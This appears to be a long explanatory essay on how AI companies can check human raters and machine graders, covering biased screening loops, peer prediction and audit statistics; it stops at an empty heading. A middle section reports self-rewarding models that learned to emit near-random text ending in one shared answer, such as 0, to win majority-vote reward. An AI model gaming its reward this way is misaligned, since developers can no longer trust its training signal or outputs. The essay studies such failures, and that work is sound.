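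Buyl and colleagues are unfair to the raters when they call these choices arbitrary, because the principles came from a separate project and Anthropic had largely let its raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The study also illustrates the danger of letting a machine set the standard. As an annotator, GPT-4o went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, compared with 9.3% and 6.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But GPT-4o had also supplied the judgments used to determine that consensus, so its score is little evidence of whether it applies the principles better than the others.

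The reply is right about cases that a guideline settles. In those cases the label records whether an answer follows the guideline, and either kind of grader can be accurate or inaccurate about that. The company should just stop calling the result a preference. But guidelines don't settle every case. In Buyl and colleagues' data, principles favoured different answers in 15–20% of pairs, and in some others no principle favoured either answer. A grader that overrules a rater on such pairs is only applying its own priorities or taste. People can read a written guideline and argue for changing it, which is much harder when the rule exists only in a model's verdicts or a reviewer's head.

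### An arithmetic answer, a medical explanation and a poem

Suppose a user asks for 17 × 24. One answer gives 408 without showing any work, and the other gives 398 after a friendly explanation. The rater picks the second. If she was told to choose the correct answer, she is wrong, and a calculator can show this better than any reviewer. An LLM from the family that produced 398 would be a riskier grader, because it might repeat the error. If she was told to choose the explanation that was easier to follow, she may well be right, and a calculator can't check that judgment.

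Judging a medical explanation involves several questions. Suppose a patient asks about a new blood pressure drug. One answer is plain but leaves out a dangerous interaction, and the other includes the warning but is full of jargon. A rater with no medical training prefers the plain one. Whether the interaction exists is a question of fact, and information from a pharmacist or a reliable database should override her judgment. The guideline determines whether the answer must mention it. But if she says that she understood only the plain answer, neither a doctor nor a machine is better placed to judge that. A single grade for the whole choice would mark her as wrong and discard her evidence that the other answer was unclear.

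Machine graders seem to be least neutral on less factual criteria. Pombal and colleagues also studied HealthBench, which scores medical chatbots against 48,562 separate criteria. Self-preference skewed models' scores by up to 10 points, and it was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy. The study compared each judge with a majority vote of five LLMs, not with doctors, so these figures measure how far a judge departs from other models. They would not reveal any mistake that most of the five shared.

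When raters compare poems, a grader can check very little. A program can count the lines of a sonnet, and a reviewer can notice that one poem copies a famous one. Beyond such checks, if 55 of 100 readers prefer one poem and 45 prefer the other, neither group is mistaken, so marking down either one can't make the data more accurate. The company can still show each reader the same pair again later to check that the preference is genuine. If it wants the taste of poets rather than the general public, it can hire poets as raters and say so in the dataset's description.

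## What happens when the ratings also train the grader?

A company can use a machine grader to screen raters' labels, then retrain the grader on the labels that passed. The retrained grader screens the next batch. Each round removes labels that contradict the current grader, so the next one has fewer corrections to learn from.

Part of such a cycle may have existed at Google. The company pays outside firms, including the Hitachi-owned GlobalLogic, to have people rate, rewrite and test answers from its Gemini models and its AI Overviews in search. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) summarises a WIRED report that more than 200 of these contractors lost their jobs in August 2025. WIRED also cited internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was training a Google AI system that could take over the raters' work, and some raters feared they were training their own replacement.

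The motive for automating the ratings would be to save money. GlobalLogic eventually hired as many as 2,000 "super raters", and at the lowest reported rate of $18 an hour, paying that many people for a 40-hour week would cost $1.44 million. But the layoffs don't show that an automatic rater was ready. GlobalLogic told one contractor that the project was ramping down, and many workers thought they were laid off for complaining about pay and conditions. Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were the employers, but that doesn't establish what the system was for.

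Every reward model is trained on people's ratings, which isn't circular in itself. It becomes circular if the model then grades the remaining raters and its developers train the next version on the labels it accepts. Goreja doesn't report that Google planned to do this.

### Three rounds with a biased grader

Suppose that, because of a bias, a grader picks the better answer on only 20% of a certain class of pairs, such as those where the shorter answer is better. Suppose also that raters judge 1,000 of these pairs and are right on 75%, that their errors are independent of the grader's, and that the company deletes every label that disagrees with the grader.

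The grader is right on 200 pairs, and the raters agree with it on 150 of those. It is wrong on 800, and the raters make the same mistake on 200 of those. The company therefore keeps 350 labels, and 150 of them (43%) are right. If the next grader reproduces these labels, it will be right 43% of the time, more than twice as often as the first.

To see what happens over several rounds, let h be the share of raters who are right when they judge for themselves, and c the share of labels they copy from the grader. Each round multiplies the grader's odds of being right (the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong) by

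(c + (1 − c)h) / (c + (1 − c)(1 − h))

The numerator is the share of the grader's correct verdicts that survive screening, and the denominator is the share of its wrong verdicts that do. With h = 0.75 and no copying, the multiplier is 3, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, then to 2.25, then to 6.75. This is Bayes' rule, with the grader's record as the starting odds and each batch of ratings as new evidence.

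| Raters right on their own | Labels copied | Screening | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | None | Yes | 20% | 43% | 69% | 87% |
| 75% | Half | Yes | 20% | 26% | 33% | 41% |
| 45% | None | Yes | 20% | 17% | 14% | 12% |
| Any | All | Yes | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 75% | None | No | 20% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 75% | Half | No | 20% | 48% | 61% | 68% |

If raters copy half their labels from the grader, the multiplier falls from 3 to 1.4, and the grader needs five rounds instead of two to become right more often than wrong. If they copy every label, or if the company overwrites disputed labels with the grader's own, the multiplier is 1 and the grader's accuracy doesn't change. If the grader is always wrong on a class of pairs, its odds of being right are zero and no multiplier can raise them, because every label that survives repeats its mistake.

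The last two rows show that screening delays improvement when the grader is badly biased. Without screening, the next grader matches the raters after one round. With screening, the grader overtakes the raters by the third round, but only because the loop treats each batch as fresh evidence. Until then, the company is using a grader that is worse than its raters.

Raters can also make a good grader worse. In Beck and colleagues' study, people were right about one emissions figure only 21% of the time. If raters were that inaccurate on a whole class of items, a grader that started out right on 80% of those items would fall to 52% after one round of training and 22% after two.

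A company that tracked only agreement between raters and the grader would miss this, because in the model agreement never falls from one round to the next, whether accuracy rises or falls. With h = 0.75 and no copying, agreement rises from 35% to 69% as the grader improves. With h = 0.45, it rises from 53.0% to 53.8% as the grader gets worse.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The calculation assumes that the next grader reproduces the mix of labels it learns from. A reward model trained on labels that are 43% right may learn to give the better answer a 43% chance. But if it can't tell the pairs in this class apart, and the company always accepts the answer it scores higher, it will be wrong every time. The grader's accuracy would then fall from 20% to zero in the first round and stay there. The same method would have produced a grader that was always right if it had used all 1,000 original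 labels, 75% of which were right.

The 87% in the third round also depends on raters making different mistakes each time. If every rater gets the same difficult quarter of the pairs wrong, more rounds can't correct those errors, and the grader can't get past 75%. h and c will also change over time. Raters who learn the grader's habits will copy it more, so the multiplier will shrink just when the company expects the loop to improve.

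The calculation also assumes that the grader learns about the biased class only from that class's labels, which errs in the opposite direction, because real models also learn from the rest of the training set. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared models trained on maths problems using their own most common answers as labels with models trained on the true answers. Each training step combines parameter updates from many problems, and a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In one model's first batch, the most common answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the training step made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

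Whether wrong labels do harm then depends on whether they push in the same direction. Let ε be the share of problems with a wrong label and B the number of problems in the batch. Let ρ_e measure how closely the pushes from wrong labels align with one another, and ρ_g how closely the pushes from correct labels do. If both kinds of label push equally hard, the size of the sideways push relative to the correct one, R, is given by

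R² = ε × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong and ρ_g is 0.02, close to a value that Wilson and colleagues measured. If the errors are unrelated (ρ_e = 0), as careless mistakes would be, the sideways push is 22% as large as the correct one in a batch of 256 problems, but only 4% as large in a batch of 10,000. If the errors share a direction (ρ_e = 0.045), as they would if raters had a common bias, the larger batch only reduces the sideways push from 47% to 45%.

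The experiments support this. Flipping up to 30% of the correct labels at random left the direction of training intact, but flipping the same share by a rule that marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right destroyed it. A grader with a length bias makes this kind of error, and so do raters who have learned to predict that grader. Random ratings waste money, but they are less likely to mislead the next grader.

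The experiment used maths problems with one correct answer and took its labels from a vote among the model's own answers. Rewards from a learned reward model, which is closer to a rating loop, worked measurably worse than the vote.

### Models that reward themselves

Researchers have also removed the raters altogether. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 solutions to each maths problem, then rewarded every solution that reached the most common answer. At their best, the resulting models scored about twice as high as the original on unseen competition problems. On two of three training sets, they did about as well as models trained on the true answers.

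The largest training set, with about 17,400 problems, gave a different result. For the first 400 to 600 steps, the self-rewarded model improved about as fast as the one trained on true answers. Then its accuracy collapsed just as its reward jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem, which made all 32 solutions agree.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of this. A model was asked how much sugar would make a solution of a certain strength. It correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both answers earned full reward because all the other attempts had also given 0 as the answer.

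The reward causes the collapse. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the most common answer to a question drives its probability towards 100%, whether or not the answer is right. The model can still improve at first because the majority answer is often right when a single attempt is not. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes the same early success and later collapse for rewards that models derive from their own outputs, and finds that small training sets can prevent the collapse.

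Other self-rewarding models score their answers instead of counting votes. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple version in which the score is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives to an answer. If a model gives one answer a 60% probability and another 20%, it will score the first 1.1 points higher (ln 3), even if the second is correct, and training then widens the gap.

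Self-rewarding can also stall. In the usual setup, a model scores several of its own answers and learns to prefer the best to the worst. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) finds that the chosen and rejected answers grow more alike as training goes on, until the model learns almost nothing from the difference between them. The paper proposes having the current model score answers from its original version as well as its own.

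The same could happen to human raters. If a model's answers become so similar that raters can only guess which is better, h falls to 50% and the multiplier becomes 1, even if the raters are honest. Any bias the grader has by then will stay. This is an inference, because none of these experiments included people whose labels a machine had screened.

Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, using a small set of problems with true answers to find when performance peaks. The equivalent for a rating loop would be a set of labels that the grader has never screened.

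### Does model collapse apply to ratings?

These failures resemble model collapse, in which a model gets worse as its developers repeatedly retrain it on its own output. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research, which found that models retrained this way can lose variety and drift away from the original data. That research also found that mixing in real data stabilises the models, and that keeping the data from earlier rounds instead of replacing it can stop the error from growing without limit.

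Yi and colleagues then asked what happens if a verifier, which may be a person or a better model, filters the output before each round of retraining. In their mathematical model, the retrained model moves steadily towards the verifier's view. If it starts five units from the truth and the verifier is one unit off, it improves until it is also one unit off. If it starts only half a unit from the truth, the same verifier eventually makes it worse. A stricter verifier speeds up the process but doesn't change where the model ends up. By analogy, a company can't remove a grader's bias by raising the passing score.

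Researchers tested this by training a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a verifier trained on 60,000 real images kept the most realistic 10% of the generator's output for retraining. The generator's error score fell to 21.2, not far from the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000 images. Without the verifier, quality got much worse. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, quality plateaued early or declined.

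That verifier had information the generator lacked, and it stayed the same throughout. In a closed rating loop, the verifier is the grader, and the company retrains it on labels its previous version approved. New information comes only from raters who judge for themselves, and screening removes their ratings when they contradict the grader. The finding that verification prevents collapse therefore gives little assurance to a company that trains its grader this way.

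Keeping the original data also helps here, provided it includes labels that disagree with the grader. Suppose a grader is always wrong on a class of pairs. The company still has 1,000 unscreened labels on that class from before it used the grader, and 750 are right. Screening then cuts a new batch of 1,000 ratings to 250 labels, all wrong. A grader trained only on the new batch will again be wrong every time. A grader trained on both sets will have 750 correct labels out of 1,250, or 60%, and can start to recover. If the company saved only the labels that passed screening, the old data will have the same bias as the new batch.

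Loss of variety also carries over, even without any errors. Suppose 70% of people prefer the reply that tells the tired user to see a doctor, and the grader also picks that reply 70% of the time. Screening keeps a label only when the two match, so the odds in favour of the doctor reply grow by a factor of 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33, each round. The grader picks it 84% of the time after one round, 93% after two and 97% after three. By then, the views of the other 30% have almost vanished from the data.

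However, old ratings compare answers from older models, so they may reveal little about the faults of newer ones, a weakness that old text doesn't have.

### How Skywork kept people in the loop

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI built the Skywork-Reward-V2 family of reward models by looking for cases where the models disagreed with people, instead of deleting them. They kept labels that people had verified separate from labels that LLMs had produced. In each of eight rounds, they trained a reward model on the LLM labels, tested it on the human-verified ones, and searched a pool of unverified pairs for more examples like those it got wrong.

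The number of new examples depended on p, the probability the reward model assigned to the human's choice. If p was 0.5 or less, meaning the model had failed to predict the choice, the team retrieved up to eight similar pairs. Otherwise they retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs at p = 0.6 and one at p = 0.9. LLMs labeled the new pairs after seeing similar pairs that people had already judged. A reward model with a bias towards long answers would therefore get extra training on pairs where people had chosen the shorter answer, if the human-verified set contained any.

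These eight rounds covered about a million pairs. The team then processed tens of millions more with no further human checks. If the reward model agreed with a pair's existing label, the pair was not relabeled. LLMs labeled the rest. The team also trained a separate reward model only on human-verified labels. They kept pairs when this model agreed with the original label and either the LLMs or the main reward model did too. In the human check described earlier, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the combined filter kept. If that rate held for all 26 million pairs in the final set, people would disagree with about 3.6 million of the labels. By Wilson and colleagues' reasoning, these would do little harm if they were scattered mistakes, but much more if they shared a bias.

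The results favour this design over simply collecting more data. In an early version, adding curated pairs improved on the first reward model, but adding 12 million uncurated pairs didn't. Showing the LLMs similar human-judged examples raised the reward model's average score by 0.9 points. The final 8-billion-parameter version averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, and 88.6 when the team also added some of the 14 million discarded pairs with their "chosen" and "rejected" labels swapped.

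But Liu and colleagues compared curation methods only in the first of the eight rounds, because repeating the whole process would have taken too long. Their experiments show that human checks improve one round of labels, but not whether the checks stopped a bias from building up over all eight.

### When raters change their standards

A grader can also become outdated even if it was right at first. A rater might like chatbot replies that open with a sentence of sympathy, but after reading 50 that open with almost the same sentence, she might find it hollow and prefer answers that get to the point. Her ratings would change because reading the answers taught her something about what she values, not because she had become careless. She couldn't easily have put this in a guideline beforehand.

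When raters adopt a new standard, a grader trained on last month's labels will treat their new choices as errors. Suppose 75% of raters have adopted the new standard, but the grader follows it on only 20% of the pairs where the two standards differ. Out of 1,000 such pairs, 750 ratings reflect the new standard and 250 reflect the old one. Screening deletes 600 of the new-standard ratings and 50 of the others, so 57% of the 350 labels left follow the old standard. The company would see rejections rise suddenly and might conclude that its raters had got worse.

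Human labels that never change can cause the same problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop for tuning an LLM judge. Developers run the judge on items that experts have scored, measure how often its scores match and how far off they are on average, study the mismatches, rewrite the judge's instructions and repeat. Most of the surrounding evidence comes from the review of legal and commercial documents. The loop isn't circular, because the scores come from experts, not the judge. But if the experts would now score the items differently, each round brings the judge closer to a standard they no longer hold.

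When raters' choices shift, they may have picked up the grader's habits rather than reconsidered their views. To learn more, a company can ask raters to judge some of last month's pairs again, without showing them the grader's verdicts or their own earlier labels. If they choose differently this time, their standards have changed. If many of them have moved away from the grader, even though disagreeing with it loses them money or work, the grader is unlikely to be the cause.

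## How can raters be checked without a circular standard?

Raters can be checked without a model's judgments by having them judge last month's pairs again and comparing the new labels with their earlier ones. Other checks compare raters' labels with those of experts, fellow raters or people who worked without a machine. Each check relies on assumptions that can fail, and each misses some kind of bad rating.

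### Hidden gold items

Khan's *How Do You Grade the Graders?* describes how Qure.ai, a health technology company, checks the annotators who transcribe calls to a health hotline in Mozambique, translate them into English and record facts such as the diseases mentioned. Callers speak Mozambican Portuguese and sometimes switch to Changana or Makhuwa mid-sentence. The company had only three annotators and decided against measuring their agreement, because all three could mishear a muffled word the same way and agree on the wrong transcription.

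Each batch of 30 calls contains three gold items that look like the rest. Software compares the annotator's work on these three with trusted answers. The pass mark is 85% for transcription and 90% for translation and for the recorded facts. The transcription score is based on how many characters need correcting. Khan calls these pass marks educated guesses.

Whether gold items are an outside check depends on who wrote the answers. At Qure.ai, a call becomes gold once the most senior annotator, administrators or doctors have written all three parts of its annotation. If they work from the recording alone, their answers don't depend on the speech models the company will train. But if they correct a machine's draft and miss that it says "malaria" where the caller said "measles", the machine's mistake becomes the official answer, and an annotator who heard the word correctly loses marks.

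The translation score does depend on a model, a neural network called COMET that compares the annotator's translation with the trusted one. COMET may score a good paraphrase too low, but the reference is still a person's answer. If COMET is offline, the company records the item as ungradable instead of giving it zero. The company also saves a fixed copy of each gold answer when the call enters a batch. Later edits therefore can't change old scores, which protects annotators from changing standards but also preserves any score based on a wrong gold answer.

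Three gold items are weak evidence of the quality of one batch. If each answer were either right or wrong, an annotator with 90% accuracy would get all three right 73% of the time, and one with 70% accuracy would do so 34% of the time. After 60 gold items, they would average 54 and 42 correct answers, which is a clear difference. At Qure.ai's limit of two batches a day, reaching 60 items takes ten working days, and a tenth of the annotators' work goes to calls the company has already annotated.

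Ordinary gold items also fail to catch raters who copy an LLM, because an LLM gets most of these items right. A company can fix this by including items that trusted people, working alone, have shown a particular LLM gets wrong. On 20 such items, a rater who is right 75% of the time would get about 15 right, and someone who copied that LLM would get none. This only works for questions with a right answer. On a question of taste, raters would lose marks for disagreeing with the item's author.

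### Asking the same rater twice

Liu and colleagues propose repeating some pairs and checking whether the rater gives the same label again. As before, she flips a coin when she isn't paying attention, and η is the share of pairs that get her attention. Even when she pays attention, she may change her mind, so two careful labels differ with probability δ/2. This gives:

P(same label twice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

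With δ = 0.1, a fully attentive rater gives the same answer on 95% of repeated items. The rate falls to 86% for a rater who pays attention 80% of the time, and to 50% for one who always flips a coin.

Expert checks are worse at detecting inattention when reasonable people disagree. If 80% of raters and 80% of experts prefer the same answer in each pair, a fully attentive rater matches an expert's label 68% of the time, and an 80% attentive rater 64.4% of the time. To tell them apart with about a 5% risk of error either way, a company would need roughly 1,900 expert-checked pairs but only about 110 repeats.

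More generally, repeats work better when 1 − δ is larger than the average of 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½), where p and p_e are the shares of raters and experts who prefer the first answer. In the example, these values are 0.9 and 0.36. If everyone preferred the same answer, the second value would be 1 and expert checks would work better. For three of four public preference datasets, Liu and colleagues estimate that even an ideal expert check would take 100 to 500 pairs per rater. If a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, the company might as well pay the experts to do the labeling. These estimates rely partly on preference models to represent people's true preferences, so they could be wrong if those models are inaccurate.

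The formula also assumes that a rater who pays attention to a pair the first time will do so the second time. If her attention is instead independent each time, a rater who is attentive 80% of the time will give the same answer on only 78.8% of repeats, and the company would estimate her attention at 64%.

A rater who copies an LLM would pass this check easily if the LLM always gives the same answer to the same pair. The rater would be 100% consistent, which is better than the attentive person's 95%. A rater who always picks the longer answer would be too. Swapping the two answers on the second showing would catch a rater who always clicks on the left, but it wouldn't catch either of these raters. Perfect consistency might look suspicious, but a rater with a good memory could achieve it too.

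Chatbot users are harder to ask to repeat a comparison, so *Users as Annotators* proposes showing them answers from a stronger and a weaker model. If attentive users prefer the stronger model 70% of the time, someone who prefers it 60% of the time gets an attention score of 0.5, halfway between paying attention and choosing at random. The standard is a ranking of the two models, which the paper suggests engineers or language experts can establish with a few dozen labels. If an LLM judge supplies the ranking, the check inherits the judge's bias. In either case, an attentive user who prefers the weaker model's style gets a low attention score.

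### Paying for consistency

Liu and colleagues compare two ways to turn such scores into pay. A binary contract pays a bonus to everyone who reaches a pass mark, while a linear contract raises pay in proportion to the score.

Suppose a company repeats 50 pairs and offers up to $40. With a pass mark of 45 matches, the fully attentive rater has about a 4% chance of losing the whole $40 through bad luck. Under a linear contract, each mismatch costs her 80 cents, and she earns $38 on average.

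The paper measures how much the company loses because it can't observe attention directly. As the number of checks n grows, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n under linear contracts and 1/√(n log n) under binary ones. No type of contract can make it shrink at a faster rate than linear contracts do. Going from 100 to 400 checks would cut the loss to about 25% of its original size with a linear contract and 44% with a binary one. The loss arises because raters dislike risk, so the company has to compensate them for the chance that bad luck will lower their pay.

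This favours many small payments over one large bonus. But the result only covers what happens with many checks and doesn't give the loss in dollars, so a company with 20 repeats can't use it to decide which contract is better. Raters in this model also choose only how attentive to be. If they can copy an LLM, both contracts reward them for it.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction uses other raters' answers as the standard. Scoring raters only on agreement would reward predictable answers. If 5% of messages are toxic, someone who marks every message "not toxic" will agree with an accurate peer about 95% of the time. Correlated agreement, an established method, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement between answers to different questions. That rater's answer to one message also matches the peer's answer to a different message 95% of the time, so the rater's score is zero.

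This doesn't stop copying, because the answers of a fairly accurate LLM agree with honest raters' answers more often than chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare only questions to which an LLM gave the same answer. Their method has four steps:

1. The company asks an LLM to label the questions, or a sample of them.
2. It picks a question that the rater answered, called the bonus question, and a peer who also answered it. The rater gains a point if the two agree.
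3. It picks another of the peer's questions, called the penalty question, to which the LLM gave the same answer as to the bonus question. The rater loses a point if her answer to the bonus question matches the peer's answer to the penalty question.
4. It repeats this many times and averages the results.

Suppose, for example, that A and B are equally likely to be the better answer, that the LLM is right 80% of the time and honest raters 75%, and that their errors are independent. Two honest raters agree on 62.5% of pairs. Their answers to different pairs match 50% of the time, and the ordinary score subtracts that rate, so each scores 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.125. A rater who copies the LLM agrees with an honest peer on 65% of pairs and scores 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15, so ordinary peer prediction pays her more than an honest rater.

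Among only the pairs where the LLM chose A, an honest rater chooses A 65% of the time. Two honest raters still agree on 62.5% of these pairs, but their answers to different pairs now match 54.5% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²), because both choose A more often than B. Their conditioned score is 0.625 − 0.545 = 0.08. The copier always chooses A, and her peer chooses A on 65% of both bonus and penalty questions, so the copier's gains and losses cancel out. The same happens where the LLM chose B.

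| Rater, scored against an honest peer | Agreement with the company's LLM | Ordinary peer prediction | Conditioned peer prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.65 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| Copies the company's LLM | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Copies another LLM | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.096 |
| Clicks at random | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The conditioned score is a close relative of the conditional mutual information described earlier.

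How well this works depends on how raters cheat. Some answer part of their work honestly and copy or guess the rest, but their opinion of an item doesn't affect whether they copy it. To deter them, the method requires that, after accounting for the LLM's labels, honest raters' answers are more closely related to each other than copied answers are to honest answers or to other copied answers. Deterring every kind of cheating requires the much stronger assumption that the company's LLM labels explain nearly all of the relationship between copied answers and the truth, and between different copiers' answers.

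Zhang and colleagues tested these assumptions with five models. The weaker assumption generally held when the copier and the company used the same model. The stronger assumption failed because separate runs of the same model were still statistically dependent after conditioning on a third run. The method therefore has no guarantee against a rater who forms her own view and then follows the LLM on selected pairs.

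To test how well cheating could be detected, the researchers replaced some of the raters in two sets of real labels with simulated cheats. One dataset had 3,459 social media comments that five workers had each labeled as hateful, offensive or toxic. The other had 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, each labeled by two ordinary raters and two experts. In the simulations, up to 20% of raters copied an LLM, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common label.

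The researchers measured how often each method scored a randomly chosen real rater higher than a randomly chosen cheat. On the preference data, with GPT-4 as the copied model, the rate was 85% for the conditioned method, 70% for ordinary peer prediction and 65% for simple agreement. In the worst tenth of trials, the conditioned method's rate was 77% or less, compared with 43% or less for ordinary peer prediction, which is worse than guessing. On the social media labels, the conditioned method beat ordinary peer prediction by only one or two percentage points.

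Some real raters still scored below the average cheat. A few may have cheated before the experiment began, since nobody knows how the original raters worked, and others may have had harder questions. A low score is therefore enough reason to review a rater's work, but not to dismiss the rater. The LLM doesn't have to label every question. Labeling half of them was enough to beat ordinary peer prediction in all but one combination of dataset and model.

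### Copiers with another model, and honest minorities

The method can fail if the copier uses a different model from the one the company uses. If that model is also right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of those of the company's model, the copier scores 0.096, more than the honest rater (see table). If her peer copies that model too, each scores 0.435. Real models share many errors, which would lower these scores, but Zhang and colleagues found that answers from a different model were often still clearly related to human answers.

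Their solution is to calculate the score with each model that raters might be using and keep the lowest result. In the example, this returns the copier's score to zero, but only if her model is on the list. When there are few copiers, or each uses a different model, older statistical methods work well because the copiers stand out from the other raters.

Conditioning also doesn't help honest raters whose views are unusual. If a fifth of raters apply the opposite standard to everyone else, and do so just as reliably, they score −0.048 on average when the company picks peers at random from the whole group. A copier scores zero, so a company that dismissed its lowest scorers would remove the minority first.

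The method can reward mistakes that raters share. For example, if most raters favour confident answers and the LLM doesn't, their bias looks like information the LLM lacks, so the method rewards it. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method could reward the wrong patterns if LLMs become much better than people at a task.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate models rather than raters. An answer scores well if it helps another model, called the expert, predict a third model's answer. Their main proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes that everyone has the same expectations about how others will answer. Without that assumption, the guarantee requires a large and diverse pool. With two possible answers, moderate differences in expectations (both of the paper's limits set to 1), a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence,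 their formula gives about 1,300 participants and as many experts. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the guarantee is of little use to a company with three annotators.

### Adjusting for severe raters

Some raters give scores on a scale instead of choosing between two answers, and some are simply harsher than others. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish correct for this with a many-facet Rasch model, which educational testers use to grade essays. It predicts how likely a rater is to give a score of k instead of the score just below it:

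ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = q − d − s − t_k

Here q is the quality of the output, d is how demanding the criterion is, s is the rater's severity, and t_k is how reluctant this rater is to move up to score k. If the choice is between 5 and 6 and q − d − t_6 is 0.4, a lenient rater (s = −0.5) will give a 6 about 71% of the time and a severe rater (s = 0.5) about 48% of the time. The spread of a rater's t values shows whether she avoids the ends of the scale.

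Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings of news summaries. Three of the 15 raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also tended to stay in the middle of the scale. In the raw averages, the best system that had learned from human feedback ranked third among the AI systems. After the adjustment, two such systems ranked above all the other AI systems and the human-written summaries. One of the two had looked worse than it was because severe raters had scored it.

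The adjustment depends on different raters scoring some of the same outputs. If one group of raters scores outputs that nobody else sees, the model can't separate harsh raters from bad outputs. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per output, with enough shared work to connect the groups. In their own data, many summaries had only one rater. They also had to fit the model separately for each system, because a joint version didn't work. Each rater's severity is therefore measured only against other raters of the same system, which makes the new ranking less secure than it looks. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

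This method penalizes unusual raters less than most methods do, because a consistently harsh rater's scores still count after the correction. But it can't detect a bias that all raters share, because that bias becomes part of the estimated quality. It also doesn't reveal whether a rater copied an LLM's scores, since those have a stable severity too. And it can't adjust choices between A and B, because they have no high or low scores.

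### Blind third judges

A third judge can settle a dispute between a rater and a machine, as the two experts did in Nahum and colleagues' study. The judge should see the answers in random order, without either label, and record a verdict before any discussion. In Qure.ai's review of its other 27 calls, by contrast, a reviewer reads the annotator's work, then accepts it or returns it with comments. This helps annotators learn, but a reviewer who has just read "malaria" is more likely to hear it in the recording.

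In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, a judge who saw only the 350 disputes would miss the 50 mistakes that the rater and the machine shared on the other 650 pairs. The company can estimate how many shared mistakes there are by also sending the judge 100 of those 650 pairs, chosen at random, without telling her which pairs were disputed. She would find about eight mistakes, which suggests about 50 in all 650. The estimate would typically be off by around 16, but it is far better than assuming there are no shared mistakes.

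This raises the judge's workload from 350 pairs to 450. The judge also has to be independent, so she shouldn't consult an LLM. On questions of taste, one judge only adds one more opinion, so the company should ask several and record how their votes split.

### An audit sample without machines

The broadest check is to have human auditors label a random sample without help from AI. The company draws the sample before screening, so that it includes labels the grader would reject. Auditors see no suggestions and no verdicts from the grader or the rater. Because raters often use LLMs, it makes sense to supervise the auditors or block their access to chatbots. The company can also use the auditors' labels for the alternative annotator test.

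Such labels are expensive, so companies combine a few of them with many machine verdicts. One method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), measures the machine's average error on the audit sample and subtracts it from the machine's overall score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula:

θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) Σ (Ŷ_j − Y_j)

Here p̂ is the share of all answers that the machine accepts, and m is the number of audited answers. For audited answer j, Ŷ_j is the machine's verdict and Y_j is the trusted verdict, with 1 for "acceptable" and 0 for "not acceptable". The paper proves that the result is right on average for any sample size.

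Suppose an LLM judge accepts 78% of 10,000 answers. In an audit of 200, it accepts 156 and the auditors accept 136, because it wrongly accepts 30 and wrongly rejects 10. It overstates the share of acceptable answers by 20 / 200, or 10 percentage points, so the corrected figure is 68%. If the auditors had copied the judge on a random half of the items, the measured error would have been only 5 points and the corrected figure 73%, and no one could have detected the copying from the calculation.

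The correction removes bias, but it may not greatly reduce the number of human labels needed. By the paper's variance formula, the corrected figure has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for the 200 human labels alone. The 10,000 machine verdicts therefore add about as much precision as 25 extra human labels would. PPI++, a refinement, gives the machine's verdicts a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how well they track the human ones. In this example, the best weight is a little under 0.6, and the result is as precise as one from about 270 human labels alone.

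*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that, with enough trusted labels, PPI++ is never less powerful than using those labels alone. With very few, the basic method can do worse, so the paper's software requires at least 15 to run, though that many doesn't guarantee a precise answer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a different correction and finds that it can also beat human labels alone if the judge is accurate enough.

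### How many labels can a judge save?

A judge that is no more accurate than the model it rates can't reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than about half. Suppose the model and the judge are each wrong 10% of the time. The most useful such judge rejects every wrong answer and an equal number of correct ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes.

The share of trusted labels it can save is at most the squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth. If f is the model's error rate, this is:

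(1 − 2f) / (2(1 − f))

At f = 0.1, the saving is 0.44, so a company that would have needed 1,000 trusted labels still needs about 560. As the model's errors become rarer, the saving approaches half but never reaches it. Judges with other patterns of error save less, and collecting more machine verdicts doesn't help. The limit matters most for the newest models, because there may be no better model to judge them.

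### Reusing an audit

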